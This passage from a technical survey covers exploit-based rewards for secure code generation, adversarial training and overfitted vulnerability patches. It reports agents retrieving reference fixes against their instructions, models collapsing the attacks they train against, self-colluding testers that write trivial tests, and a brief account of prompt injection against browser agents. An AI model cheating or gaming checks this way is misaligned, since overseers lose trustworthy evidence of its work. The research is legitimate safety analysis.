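| GPT-OSS-20B | 14.3 | 14.3 | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.3 | 22.7 | 27.7 | 31.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0 | 26.1 | 33.6 | 38.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.2 | 26.9 | 36.1 | 40.3 |

GPT-5.4 succeeded on 20% of the tasks with a single probe and on 40% with 10 to 20 probes. The weakest attacker reached only 17%, partly because it produced an average of 4.5 probes when asked for 10 to 20. GPT-5.4 produced nearly 15, and they covered a wider range of flaws.

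A program that withstands one of these attackers may therefore fail against another. A team's report that its finder found nothing means little unless the team also gives the attacker's name and budget. Qwen3-8B, the attacker used in the training runs, is smaller than any of the four in this table, and Le and colleagues did not measure its success rate. It probably missed many flaws. The reward still worked well, which suggests that a finder can miss many flaws and remain useful if the ones it reports are usually real.

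Telling the attacker which type of flaw to look for made little difference. When GPT-5.4 received the correct flaw type for each task, it succeeded on 26.1% of the tasks with two to five probes, compared with 26.9% without the hint. Giving it a wrong flaw type lowered the success rate to 16.8%. GPT-5.4 could apparently work out the likely flaw from the code but had trouble turning the idea into a working attack.

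Some of the programs the attacker flagged may be sound, so the success rate in the table doesn't measure the share of flawed programs it caught. Before any repair, about 38% of GPT-5.4's programs failed CWEval's combined tests, some of them only because they did not work. An attacker that succeeds on 40% of the tasks is therefore probably raising some false alarms or finding flaws that CWEval doesn't test for.

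False alarms add up as the number of probes grows. On CWEval's own attacks, the full verifier wrongly flagged 2.73% of the harmless runs. If such errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a sound program after $n$ probes would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.0273)^n,$$

which is 13% for 5 probes and 34% for 15. The errors are probably not independent, since a program that confuses the verifier once is likely to do so again, and this would make the true figures lower. But a bigger budget clearly has a price. In a repair loop, the price is a few needless revisions. In reinforcement learning, it is a penalty on correct code, so the best budget for training may be smaller than the best budget for finding flaws.

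### Exploits as a reward for coding agents

In the FALCON training runs, the models wrote short programs. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecureVibe*, applied a similar reward to a coding agent, a model that edits a project's files and runs commands. They started from a 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model, five times the size of the largest model in the FALCON runs.

Many of the training tasks came from AutoBaxBench, where the agent builds the server side of a web application. A language model wrote the exploits for these tasks. According to *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025), the system runs each proposed exploit against a reference solution, and a model uses the logs to judge whether the verdict is right or the exploit needs more work. The system then alters the solution's security and checks that the exploit's verdict changes to match. Alterations that break the functional tests don't count.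 Some exploits have to retrieve a random string planted on the server, which proves that the attack worked. The remaining training tasks came from real projects, where the security tests accompany past fixes.

Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned the agent on successful examples. Besides coding, these included identifying the likely flaws in a planned feature and writing security tests. Reinforcement learning followed, with the reward

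$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the code works and survives the attacks,} \\ 0.5 & \text{if it works but is vulnerable,} \\ -0.5 & \text{if it does not work.} \end{cases}$$

An agent that submits nothing gets a reward of −1. Broken code earns no credit for being secure, so this reward avoids the problem seen in the early REAL runs, where trained models produced empty programs or programs stripped of their functionality.

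The agent improved on two benchmarks it had not trained on, SusVibes and BaxBench. BaxBench has the same format as AutoBaxBench, but its applications are different and experts designed its exploits. A defence that stopped only the machine-written exploits would have helped little on BaxBench. The functional-and-secure rate rose by 6.9 points across all of BaxBench.

The most useful results are for types of flaw that appear in neither training set. The task counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

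| Test tasks with unseen flaw types | Outcome | Untrained | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench, 140 tasks | works | 44 | 47 | 55 |
| | works and is secure | 15 | 19 | 25 |
| SusVibes, 78 tasks | works | 16 | 24 | 26 |
| | works and is secure | 6 | 10 | 12 |

The agent wrote more working programs, and a larger share of them were secure, rising from 34% to 45% on BaxBench. The reinforcement learning stage accounts for only six extra tasks on BaxBench and two on SusVibes, so the evidence for that stage alone is thin. Still, it suggests that the agent learned to write safer code in general, which earlier methods such as SafeCoder had not reliably taught. A control run with the same training but no security tests would show how much of the improvement comes from the attacks rather than from extra programming practice.

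Wang and colleagues also report gains on 520 tasks that they describe as held out. However, their appendix lists the same numbers of tasks from the same two sources as reinforcement learning data, so the model may have been trained on these tasks. The results on unfamiliar benchmarks are therefore safer to rely on.

An agent learns little from an exploit-based reward when it almost never succeeds. On AutoBaxBench, about 30% of the agent's attempts earned the full reward, but only 15% did on the tasks from real projects. For unsafe file uploads, no attempt in training succeeded, so the agent had no secure answers to learn from.

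To get round this, the team tried a second method that combined the reward with a teacher, which was the same model with security hints in its prompt. The agent learned to match the teacher's predictions without seeing the hints. On the unseen flaw types in SusVibes, the agent trained this way solved 15 tasks, three more than with the reward alone, but on BaxBench it solved only 19. Hints that named the type of flaw barely helped, which is consistent with the finding that GPT-5.4 gained nothing as an attacker from knowing the flaw type. The useful hints gave concrete inputs and the safe response to each.

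### Attack tests as a filter

Danqing Wang, who led the SecureVibe work, also led *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which used attack tests to choose training examples. Its tasks come from real security fixes in open-source projects. The team removed the affected feature from each project and asked agents to rebuild it from a description that didn't mention the flaw. A language model wrote the security tests, and the team kept a set of tests only if at least one of them failed on the old vulnerable version and passed on the fixed one.

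The tests look for the effect of an attack and leave the defence open. If an attacker tries to reach a private page, for instance, the program may refuse the request or redirect it. Tests by the projects' own maintainers were often stricter and demanded a detail of the original fix. On 2,450 working solutions, the two kinds of test compared as follows:

| Tests written by | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
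|---|---|---|
| Maintainers | 98.3% | 16.7% |
| Language model | 98.6% | 2.8% |

The maintainers' tests rejected every secure solution on 33 of the 183 tasks that had at least one, while the model-written tests did so on only four. These false alarms matter for training because using such tests as a filter would discard every secure example for those tasks, and using them as a reward would give the model no credit for any secure solution.

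Both catch rates are probably too high. The two kinds of test agreed on 93% of the solutions, and Wang and colleagues assumed those shared results were correct. They ran a separate attack only where the tests disagreed, so code with a flaw that both tests missed counted as secure.

The team then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on another model's solutions that had passed the model-written tests. On SusVibes, its functional-and-secure rate rose from 2.1% to 5.9%, compared with 4.8% when the solutions were filtered with the maintainers' tests. On 82 new JavaScript and TypeScript tasks, the rate rose from zero to 8.5%, compared with 6.1% with the maintainers' tests. The better results may come from having more data, since the model-written tests were available for 679 tasks and the maintainers' tests for 347. On SusVibes, the share of working code that was secure was almost the same with either filter,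 at 21% and 22%.

Agents in these experiments sometimes passed by looking up the original solution instead of writing their own. In 5,174 SusVibes runs with the project's history and the internet available, the agent found and used the reference code 16% of the time, although its instructions forbade this. For one model the figure was 40%. The AuraForge team therefore deleted the project history, removed other local copies and blocked the network, and the SecureVibe team banned online retrieval during evaluation. Attack tests can't catch this cheating, because the copied code is secure. Rewarding these passes would train the agent to search for existing fixes, which doesn't help when it has to write new code.

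## Adversarial training, where the attacks are renewed as the model learns

In adversarial training, the attacks change along with the model, whereas FALCON's probes stayed the same throughout training even as the model's code changed. At every step, the training program attacks the current model and then trains it on the results. Researchers have tried this on image classifiers since about 2014 and have tested the trained classifiers against much stronger attacks than code models usually face.

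An image classifier looks at a picture and gives it a label, such as "horse". Changes too slight for a person to notice can make an accurate classifier give the wrong label, and researchers call a picture altered in this way an adversarial example. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defender's task as a min-max problem:

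$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(x+\delta,\; y;\; \theta)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a picture, $y$ is its correct label, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over labelled pictures. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the pixels, chosen from the permitted set $\mathcal{S}$. The loss $L$ is high when a model with weights $\theta$ does badly on the altered picture. The inner part of the formula is the attack, which searches for the permitted change with the highest loss. The outer part is the training, which adjusts the weights to make that worst-case loss as low as possible on average.

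The set $\mathcal{S}$ is usually a small "ball" around the picture. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, each pixel value may usually change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

If the loss were low for every permitted change, no permitted attack could fool the classifier. In practice, training has to rely on an attack that only approximates the worst change. The attack that needs the least compute takes one step. It computes the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to raise the loss, and shifts every pixel in that direction by the maximum permitted amount. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one.

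Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier against seven-step PGD. It correctly labelled 87.3% of unaltered pictures and 50.0% of those altered by the training attack. Accuracy was 45.8% under a stronger 20-step attack, so most of the robustness was real. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures to see how close it came to the worst case. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. Worse changes may still exist, but they must be hard to find by following gradients.

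The classifier also had to be large enough. Some small networks trained against PGD ended up giving every picture the same label, although they could learn to classify ordinary pictures accurately. This resembles the empty programs in the early REAL runs, since a constant answer is useless but an attack can't change it.

### How a model can weaken the training attack

A one-step attack takes much less computation, but training against it can fail to make the model robust. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explain in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that the training loss can fall either because the model becomes robust or because its gradients become so misleading that the attack no longer finds the damaging changes. They relate the second outcome to reward hacking, in which a system raises its score in a way its designer did not intend.

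They found this in a version of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, that another team had trained against a one-step attack. They compared that attack with a variant that first moves a small distance in a random direction. The table gives the percentage of pictures that each model mislabelled.

| Attack | Ordinary model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| One-step attack used in training | 69.6 | 26.6 |
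| The same attack after a small random step | 80.0 | 64.8 |

The trained model resists the training attack almost every time, but a variant that uses no more gradient computations still fools it on most pictures.

These figures also give a rough estimate of the training attack's catch rate, meaning the share of vulnerable pictures it finds. Without an attack, both models get 22% of pictures wrong. The variant adds 58 percentage points of errors for the ordinary model and 43 for the trained one, so training made about a quarter of the vulnerable pictures safe. The training attack adds 48 points for the ordinary model and only 5 for the trained one. Measured against the variant, its catch rate fell from about 82% to 11%, so most of the apparent improvement came from the model evading the training attack. The experiments with static analysers did not include this before-and-after measurement.

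Pictures made by attacking the trained model were also less effective against other models. They caused an ordinary Inception v3 to err 36% of the time, compared with 42% to 44% for pictures made by attacking two other ordinary models. Training had therefore made the attack itself less effective, and had not just taught the model to recognise the altered pictures.

To remedy this, Tramèr and colleagues took some of the training attacks from other, fixed models, whose gradients the model being trained couldn't affect. They then tested the classifiers with attacks made on models not used in training. The worst error rate fell from 40.8% to about 34% for Inception v3, and from 34.5% to 27.0% for a second classifier. Adding more source models helped only marginally, so the team attributed the benefit mainly to separating the attacks from the model being trained. However, stronger attacks aimed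 directly at the trained models still succeeded.

Fixed attacks, like FALCON's fixed probes, therefore have the advantage that the trainee can't weaken them, but they don't adapt to new weaknesses.

### Catastrophic overfitting

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed that a one-step attack can be good enough for training if it starts from a random point in the ball. They tested their CIFAR-10 classifiers against a strong version of PGD with 50 steps and ten random restarts.

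| Attack used in training | Accuracy without attack (%) | Accuracy under strong PGD (%) | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step from the original picture | 85.18 | 0.00 | 12 |
| The same, with training stopped early | 71.14 | 38.86 | 8 |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81 | 46.06 | 12 |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05 | 0.00 | 12 |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.46 | 50.69 | 69 |

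The first and fourth classifiers have no robustness, although they are the two most accurate on unaltered pictures. Wong and colleagues call this failure catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero during training. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a run in which the drop came around the 13th pass over the data, just as accuracy under the one-step training attack jumped. Someone who monitored only the training attack would have thought the model was improving.

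Wong and colleagues could partly rescue such runs by testing a small batch of training images with PGD and stopping when accuracy fell. Egashira and colleagues later found something similar in arithmetic experiments, where occasionally using a better checker rescued some runs. The collapse remains a problem, and *SORA* (2026) still includes plain one-step training in its comparisons to show how well newer methods avoid it.

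The cause may be that the failed attacks were too narrow. An attack that takes a full step from the original picture changes each pixel by the maximum or not at all, so the model never trains on changes in between. Wong and colleagues conclude that training attacks can be weak if they cover the whole range of permitted changes, but that the final evaluation needs strong ones. They also confirmed that the faster attack produced real robustness in a small classifier of handwritten digits, using an exact method that proves whether any permitted change to a picture would fool the classifier. The classifier trained on the faster attack was provably correct on 96.8% of pictures, compared with 96.7% for one trained with PGD.

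FALCON's results fit this conclusion, since a small model's probes were enough to improve the code. By the same reasoning, probes that always use the same few inputs would be more dangerous than varied probes from a mediocre attacker.

### Defences that only appeared robust

Researchers outside the original team often find these failures. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed that their defence was robust to an attacker who knew everything about it. Seven of the defences relied on gradients that were missing, random or otherwise useless to an attacker, in some cases perhaps unintentionally.

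Athalye and colleagues designed attacks for this problem and completely defeated six of the seven defences, which kept between 0% and 9% accuracy under attack. They partly defeated the seventh, which kept 55%. The remaining two defences both used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' classifier kept 47% accuracy, close to the figure they had reported. The other kept 15%, even though the attack could change each pixel only half as much.

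One sign of a false defence is that a one-step attack beats one with many steps, or that random search finds errors a gradient attack misses. In either case, the stronger attack has probably stalled. Another sign is that the attack still falls short of 100% success with no limit on changes, since an attacker who can change a picture completely can fool any classifier.

Only some of these signs would be useful for code. If a weak finder detects flaws that a much stronger one misses, the discrepancy is worth investigating. But finding no more flaws with a larger attack budget isn't suspicious in itself, because a sound program withstands any number of attacks.

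### Attacks of a different kind

Even real robustness may apply only to the kind of attack used in training. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 classifiers on 100 ImageNet classes, each classifier against one of eight kinds of attack. They also tested classifiers against six kinds that were not part of their training, including snow, fog and warping, all optimised to cause errors. On their scale, a score of 100 means a classifier does about as well as one trained specifically against that attack.

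The table shows what happened when they trained against small changes to every pixel and raised the permitted size of those changes.

| Size of change in training | Accuracy without attack (%) | Score on the training attack | Average score on six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
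| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

At first, the training improves the scores on all the attacks, and the score on the unseen ones triples. The score on the unseen attacks then levels off and falls, while the score on the training attack is still rising. Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall when they optimised language models against a proxy reward. Here, though, the attacks were renewed throughout training, so renewal alone doesn't prevent a model from specialising in one kind of attack.

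The choice of training attack also affects the score. Classifiers trained against an attack that limits the total change to a picture, rather than the change to each pixel, scored as high as 50.7 on the unseen attacks. Kang and colleagues found it hard to improve on this score with adversarial training alone.

A code model could specialise in the same way. Training it only on injection attacks, for example, might also reduce other flaws for a while, but better results on injection would not show whether those other flaws were still decreasing. The agent in the SecureVibe experiments did improve on types of flaw it had not trained on. Kang and colleagues' results are a reason to measure untrained flaws several times during training, because a single measurement at the end could miss the point where the gains began to reverse.

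### How far image classifiers have come

By 2026, the best CIFAR-10 classifiers were much more robust than those of 2017, but they still failed on about a quarter of attacked pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 classifiers listed on RobustBench, a public ranking that uses a standard set of four attacks. The 98 classifiers trained for the usual CIFAR-10 test averaged 53.44% accuracy under attack. The best of them had 75.28% accuracy under attack and 93.6% on unaltered pictures, compared with 99.5% on unaltered pictures for the best ordinary classifier.

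More computing power probably won't close the gap. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers of many sizes and fitted curves to the results. Their best model used 300 million synthetic pictures and reached 74%. From the curves, they predict slow progress towards a ceiling of about 90%. Reaching it would take around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the top chips of the time.

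The ceiling comes partly from the test itself. In a small study, people also scored only about 90% on the attacked pictures, because the permitted changes, though tiny, had altered roughly one in ten so much that the original label no longer fitted.

### Language models and automated attackers

In prompt injection, a related attack on language models, an attacker plants instructions in a web page or email, and an AI agent that reads the text may follow them instead of its user's request. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google DeepMind tests defences first against fixed attacks and then against adaptive ones, which adjust to the defence. It also fine-tunes Gemini 2.5 on attacks and tests the resulting model against adaptive attacks, both alone and combined with other defences. The adaptive tests are essential because the broken image defences had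 looked strong until someone designed attacks for them.

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes OpenAI's continuing version of this process for the agent in its Atlas browser. According to ITPro, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an attacker that learns from its own successes and failures. The company then trains new versions of the agent against its best attacker, prioritizing the attacks that currently work. This is close to Mądry and colleagues' formula, except that a second language model searches for the attack without a gradient to guide it.

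TechInformed reports that the automated attacker found a new class of prompt injections, after which OpenAI released an adversarially trained version of the agent. The discovery suggests that earlier safeguards had not covered this class, much as Kang and colleagues' classifiers did poorly on unfamiliar attacks. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

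To know whether such training teaches general resistance, a developer would have to measure how often an attacker not used in the training succeeds. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites work in which larger language models were not consistently more robust, although accuracy normally improves with size. Coding models may therefore not become secure just because they program better.

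### Coders trained together with test writers

The closest use of adversarial training in programming pairs a coder, which writes programs, with a tester, which writes unit tests to break them. The tester can write a wrong test, which rejects correct programs, or a test so easy that faulty programs pass. If the tester's reward depends only on how many programs fail, it can get that reward by writing wrong tests. If it is also rewarded when the coder passes, trivial tests give it the highest reward.

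CURE, described in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), uses a single model as both coder and tester. For each task, the model writes several programs and several tests. The system runs every program against all of these tests and against some tests known to be correct. A generated test can therefore earn credit for separating good programs from bad ones, not merely for making programs fail.

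The coder improved on five benchmarks. For models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, accuracy rose by 5.3%, and by 9.0% when the system picked the best of several answers. The trained tester then supplied the reward for further reinforcement learning without human-written tests, which also improved coding. But the tester had already learned from correct tests, so the result doesn't show that a coder and a tester can improve each other with no outside check.

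UTRL trains two models together: a tester that learns to catch the coder's bugs, and a coder that learns to pass the tester's tests. According to *RM-RF* (2026), a small Qwen model trained this way wrote better tests than GPT-4.1, though a better tester doesn't necessarily produce a better coder. A related system, ATGen, also trains a tester by reinforcement learning and changes the difficulty of the material during training. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review of the field, notes that UTRL still uses reference programs during training and that CURE still uses correct tests. Both systems therefore still rely on evidence from outside the adversary.

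*Code-A1* (2026) reports that a model playing both roles can also collude with itself by writing trivial tests that its own programs pass. The method therefore uses two models with opposed rewards, and the resulting coder matched or beat coders trained on human-annotated tests. As in Tramèr and colleagues' experiments, the remedy was to reduce the trainee's influence over the attack.

Learning can also stall, as *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) explains. A useful test must accept a correct program and reject a plausible wrong one. A reward that ignores the first requirement encourages reward hacking, but if the reward requires both from the start, the tester earns it too rarely to learn much. The method therefore trains the tester in two stages, first to write tests that a correct program passes, then to break particular wrong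 programs. These wrong programs come from the coder as it trains, so the tester keeps up with the coder's changing mistakes. The coder's reward comes only from the dataset's tests, so a bad tester can't mislead it directly.

*ACE* (2026) doesn't require the adversary to state the correct output for the inputs it writes. One model alternates between writing programs and writing difficult inputs. The system selects programs for fine-tuning by how they behave on both the difficult inputs and the known correct tests. Le and colleagues made a similar choice for FALCON's attacker.

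CURE and Code-A1 give reasonable evidence that a coder can improve by training against a changing opponent, at least when something outside the pair checks that the tests are valid. *LLM-Based Test Generation* recommends evaluating the tester more strictly, by freezing it and then trying it on new tasks, separately collected mistakes and programs from other model families. All of these systems look for ordinary bugs, though. Finding vulnerabilities is harder, because the task description often doesn't mention the unsafe behaviour.

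### Where the comparison with secure code fails

For a coding model, Mądry and colleagues' formula would look like this:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\; \mathbb{E}_{p\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid t)}\left[\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}} V(p,a)\right]$$

The model $\pi_\theta$ receives a task $t$ and writes a program $p$. The attacker chooses an attack $a$ from the set $\mathcal{A}$, and $V$ is 1 if the attack makes the program do something unsafe and 0 otherwise. Attacks on a classifier or a browser agent go through the model's input, but here the attacker targets only the program. A model could resist every prompt injection and still write programs full of SQL injection flaws.

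The set $\mathcal{A}$ also has no natural boundary. An attacker can send a program any input that it accepts, in any order, and a one-character difference can decide whether an attack works. For images, the small ball limits the search, and the correct label is likely to stay the same within it. Code has no such ball, so someone must define what counts as unsafe, as Le and colleagues did with FALCON's hand-written rules.

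Code has an advantage over images, however, because some of its flaws have a standard defence. A parameterised query, for example, stops every SQL injection through the value it protects, including attacks that nobody tried in training. Image classifiers have no comparable fix, and the best of them still fail on a quarter of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures. Code generators could therefore become much more robust than image classifiers, at least against flaws that have a standard defence. Such a defence also need not make the code less functional, whereas robust classifiers generally lose some accuracy on ordinary pictures.

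Finding good attacks is harder for programs. PGD can follow a gradient to a damaging change, but an attacker of programs has to read the code, guess and test. No gradient runs from a successful exploit back to the line that caused it, so the coding model usually learns from a single score. The exact effect that Tramèr and colleagues found requires gradients, but a looser version can occur without them. If the attacker reads each new program before choosing its attacks, training could favour programs whose flaws are harder to spot.

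Renewing the attacks would also take a lot of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a ten-step attack multiplies the computation for each step of image training by nine. Wong and colleagues' results suggest that less might be enough if a modest model supplied varied attacks during training and a much stronger one made occasional checks. They showed that this works for images, where a random starting point is enough to make the attacks varied. For programs, the attacker would need different ideas about what might go wrong, which a weak one may lack.

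## Repairs that stop one exploit and leave the flaw

Automated repair systems choose which code to keep mainly by testing it against a single attack. A system starts with a flawed program and an exploit, which is an input or script that triggers the flaw. It writes a patch and replays the exploit. If the exploit no longer works, the patch has passed the main test.

Automated program repair had this problem long before language models wrote patches. GenProg, an early repair system for ordinary bugs, deleted, copied and swapped statements in a faulty program until it passed the project's tests. In 2015 Qi and colleagues re-examined the published patches from GenProg and two similar systems. Most of the patches gave wrong output even on the tests, and had been accepted because the scripts that ran the tests contained errors. The overwhelming majority amounted to deleting functionality. Qi and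 colleagues then built a system that could only remove functionality, and it found at least as many correct patches as the others. Researchers call a patch overfitted when it satisfies the checks that guided the repair but doesn't fix the underlying bug.

### How repair systems check a patch

*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque and colleagues, 2026) describes three common checks on a repair. The repair system replays the exploit, runs the project's own tests to see whether the program still works, and sometimes uses a fuzzer to look for similar inputs that still crash it.

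An exploit can fail on replay even if the patch hasn't fixed the flaw. Some flaws show up only on some runs, so Le, Shi and Xing (2026) ran each exploit ten times in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*. An exploit also fails if the patched program no longer builds, so when a replayed exploit fails, the system in Wu, Eykholt and colleagues' *The History Is the Detector* (2026) removes the patch and confirms that the exploit works again.

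These precautions don't help if the patch blocks the exploit for too narrow a reason. Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *P2PATCH*, give an example from plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. An archive contains a name for each file, and the library used to write the file wherever that name led. An attacker could call a file `../escape.txt`, where `..` means "the folder above", and so write outside the folder that the user had chosen. In 2016 the maintainers added a check. In simplified form, for a target folder called `/tmp/x/target`, it reads:

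```java
if (!path.startsWith("/tmp/x/target")) reject(path);
```

The malicious name leads to `/tmp/x/escape.txt`, which the library rejects because it doesn't start with `/tmp/x/target`. But the check still accepts `../target_EVIL/f`, which leads to `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f`, in a neighbouring folder whose path starts with the same characters. Replaying the exploit or trying names that lead further up the directory tree would not reveal this flaw. More than nine years later, the maintainers changed the comparison to `/tmp/x/target/`, and the added slash excludes the neighbouring folder.

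A patch can also block valid input. PHP's `range()` function used to crash on `range(9.9, [])`. Le, Shi and Xing describe a plausible patch that, at the point of the crash, throws an error unless both arguments are strings. It stops the crash and passes PHP's existing tests, but it rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP should accept.

### How many accepted patches fail wider checks

Le, Shi and Xing collected 112 past bugs from 84 projects written in C/C++, Go and Rust. As a wider check, they ran each patch against the tests that the project's developers had added with the official fix, which the agents had not seen. The table gives the percentage of bugs for which each model's patch passed these tests.

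| Model | Blocks the exploit | Passes the older tests | Passes the developers' new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7 | 97.3 | 43.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8 | 94.6 | 48.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2 | 94.6 | 60.7 |

The older tests reject almost nothing. With Opus 4.7, about a third of the patches that blocked the exploit failed the new tests.

Not all of those patches leave a security hole. Some may fail because they break a feature while removing the flaw, as in the PHP example. Others may fail because the tests are too strict, as some maintainers' tests were in the AuraForge experiments. *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026) describes a benchmark in which five security tests rejected valid fixes. Correcting the tests raised the models' scores by 3 to 7 points.

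In another experiment, the team had Sonnet 4.0 patch the 62 Go bugs, first from a description alone and then from a description plus the exploit's source code. With the source code, 16 more patches blocked the exploit, but only 4 more passed the developers' tests. On the 25 C/C++ bugs, where most exploits were unreadable binary files, seeing the exploit changed neither score. The team ran each condition only once, so small differences mean little. Still, the Go result suggests that the model used the exploit mostly to work out what to block and learned much less from it about the flaw.

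In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used stricter checks on 213 C/C++ tasks. To make the tasks hard, they chose flaws whose cause lies outside the functions named in the crash report. They also moved old flaws into newer versions of each project and altered the surrounding code, because on an earlier benchmark about a quarter of the agents' patches closely matched the developers' published fixes. They ran two fuzzers for ten minutes each on every task, which typically yielded a few dozen more crashing inputs as well as harmless ones. A patch had to stop all the crashes, give the same output as a hand-checked repair on the harmless inputs, and pass the project's unit tests.

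On average, the 11 agents blocked the original exploit with 83.1% of their patches but solved only 45.3% of the tasks. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, blocked the exploit on 207 tasks. With 33 of those patches, the program still crashed on a related input. Another 48 stopped every known crash but changed what the program did on harmless inputs or broke its unit tests.

Replaying the exploit is also a poor way to rank agents. OpenHands, an open-source agent framework, blocked 96% of the exploits and solved 42% of the tasks with GPT-5. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it blocked fewer exploits (78%) but solved slightly more tasks (44%).

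The most common mistake, adding a check near the crash without fixing the cause, accounted for 41 of Codex's 81 rejected patches. Some agents deleted functionality, as GenProg had. Buttercup, for example, stopped an overflow in the network tool nDPI by deleting the block of code that extracted data about encrypted connections.

Changed output can be a sign that a patch has left the flaw in place. Shen and colleagues examined the 18 Codex patches that failed only the output comparison and found that none had fixed the flaw. They also reviewed by hand the Codex patches that their checks had accepted, and found that 7.1% left the cause partly unfixed.

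Agents do better on less selective tasks. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* covers 63 flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition in finding and repairing vulnerabilities. A 2025 baseline agent repaired 33 of them correctly, while the best agents in early 2026 each repaired about 45. The share of accepted patches that were correct rose from about 62% to 80%.

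Le, Shi and Xing warn that developers increasingly train models on repair attempts that passed such checks, so every bad patch they accept becomes an example to imitate. But none of these repair experiments updated a model's weights. They measure how often exploit replay accepts a bad patch, which is roughly the error rate that a reward based on replay would have at the start of training. They can't show whether training would then make bad patches more common, and the experiments with faulty verifiers by Zhang and by Egashira and colleagues suggest different answers. Companies may already have trained their commercial models on similar checks, which could partly explain the tendency to patch at the crash site, but there is no public evidence either way.

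### The dispute over 1Password's study

In August 2026 the password-manager company 1Password published a much bleaker result, which led to a public dispute. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, used six severe flaws, including Copy Fail in the Linux kernel. All were too recent for the models to have seen much about them in training, and each official fix had to change several files, functions or code paths.

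GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each made 540 attempts to repair every flaw, under three working arrangements and nine prompts. Some prompts gave wrong information about the cause or the fix, to imitate mistaken developers. The team excluded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked for the official patch, which left 6,080.

According to 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), 26.0% of these patches closed every known route to the flaw without harming the program. Another 20.1% closed the flaw but wrongly changed other behaviour. The remaining 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one, or both. TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* reports that 49.3% of all the patches left at least one route open, 2.3% only added a new flaw, and 2.2% did both.

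The security company Trail of Bits published a critical review in September. Wheeler summarises its objections in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation. Some prompts told the agents to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to run tests, and the models ran at their default reasoning settings instead of the highest available. Trail of Bits also found that 86% of patches (2,634 of 3,067) blocked the supplied exploit, after excluding cases where the model seemed to have used the official fix, but said this figure is far too generous as a measure of repair.

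Both figures can be right, because a patch that blocks one exploit may leave other routes open or break something else. The closest match to the 86% in 1Password's results is about 48%, the share of patches that closed every known route to the original flaw, including patches that caused other problems. PatchBench found a similar kind of gap when it applied a narrow and a wide check to the same patches. The percentages come from sets of different sizes, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the share of incomplete patches.

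Wrong information in the prompts explains only part of the low success rate. When the prompts contained only correct, vetted information, 31% of patches succeeded, compared with 15% when they contained wrong information. But this comparison doesn't show what the models could have done with more reasoning effort and freedom to test. 1Password has since acknowledged feedback that its constraints may have held the agents back, and calls stronger verification a useful next question.

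The 26% is also uncertain because the two models graded the patches themselves. Mierczuk and colleagues averaged the two models' grades and flagged disagreements for human review. Language models that judge code can raise many false alarms, as the CWEval results showed, so some sound patches may have been graded as failures. On the other hand, more than a third of the patches that 1Password counted as closing the flaw were fragile. For a flaw in Spring AI, a software library, the models often kept an unsafe evaluator and escaped certain characters in its input, which marks them as ordinary text. A proper fix would have replaced the evaluator with a restricted one.

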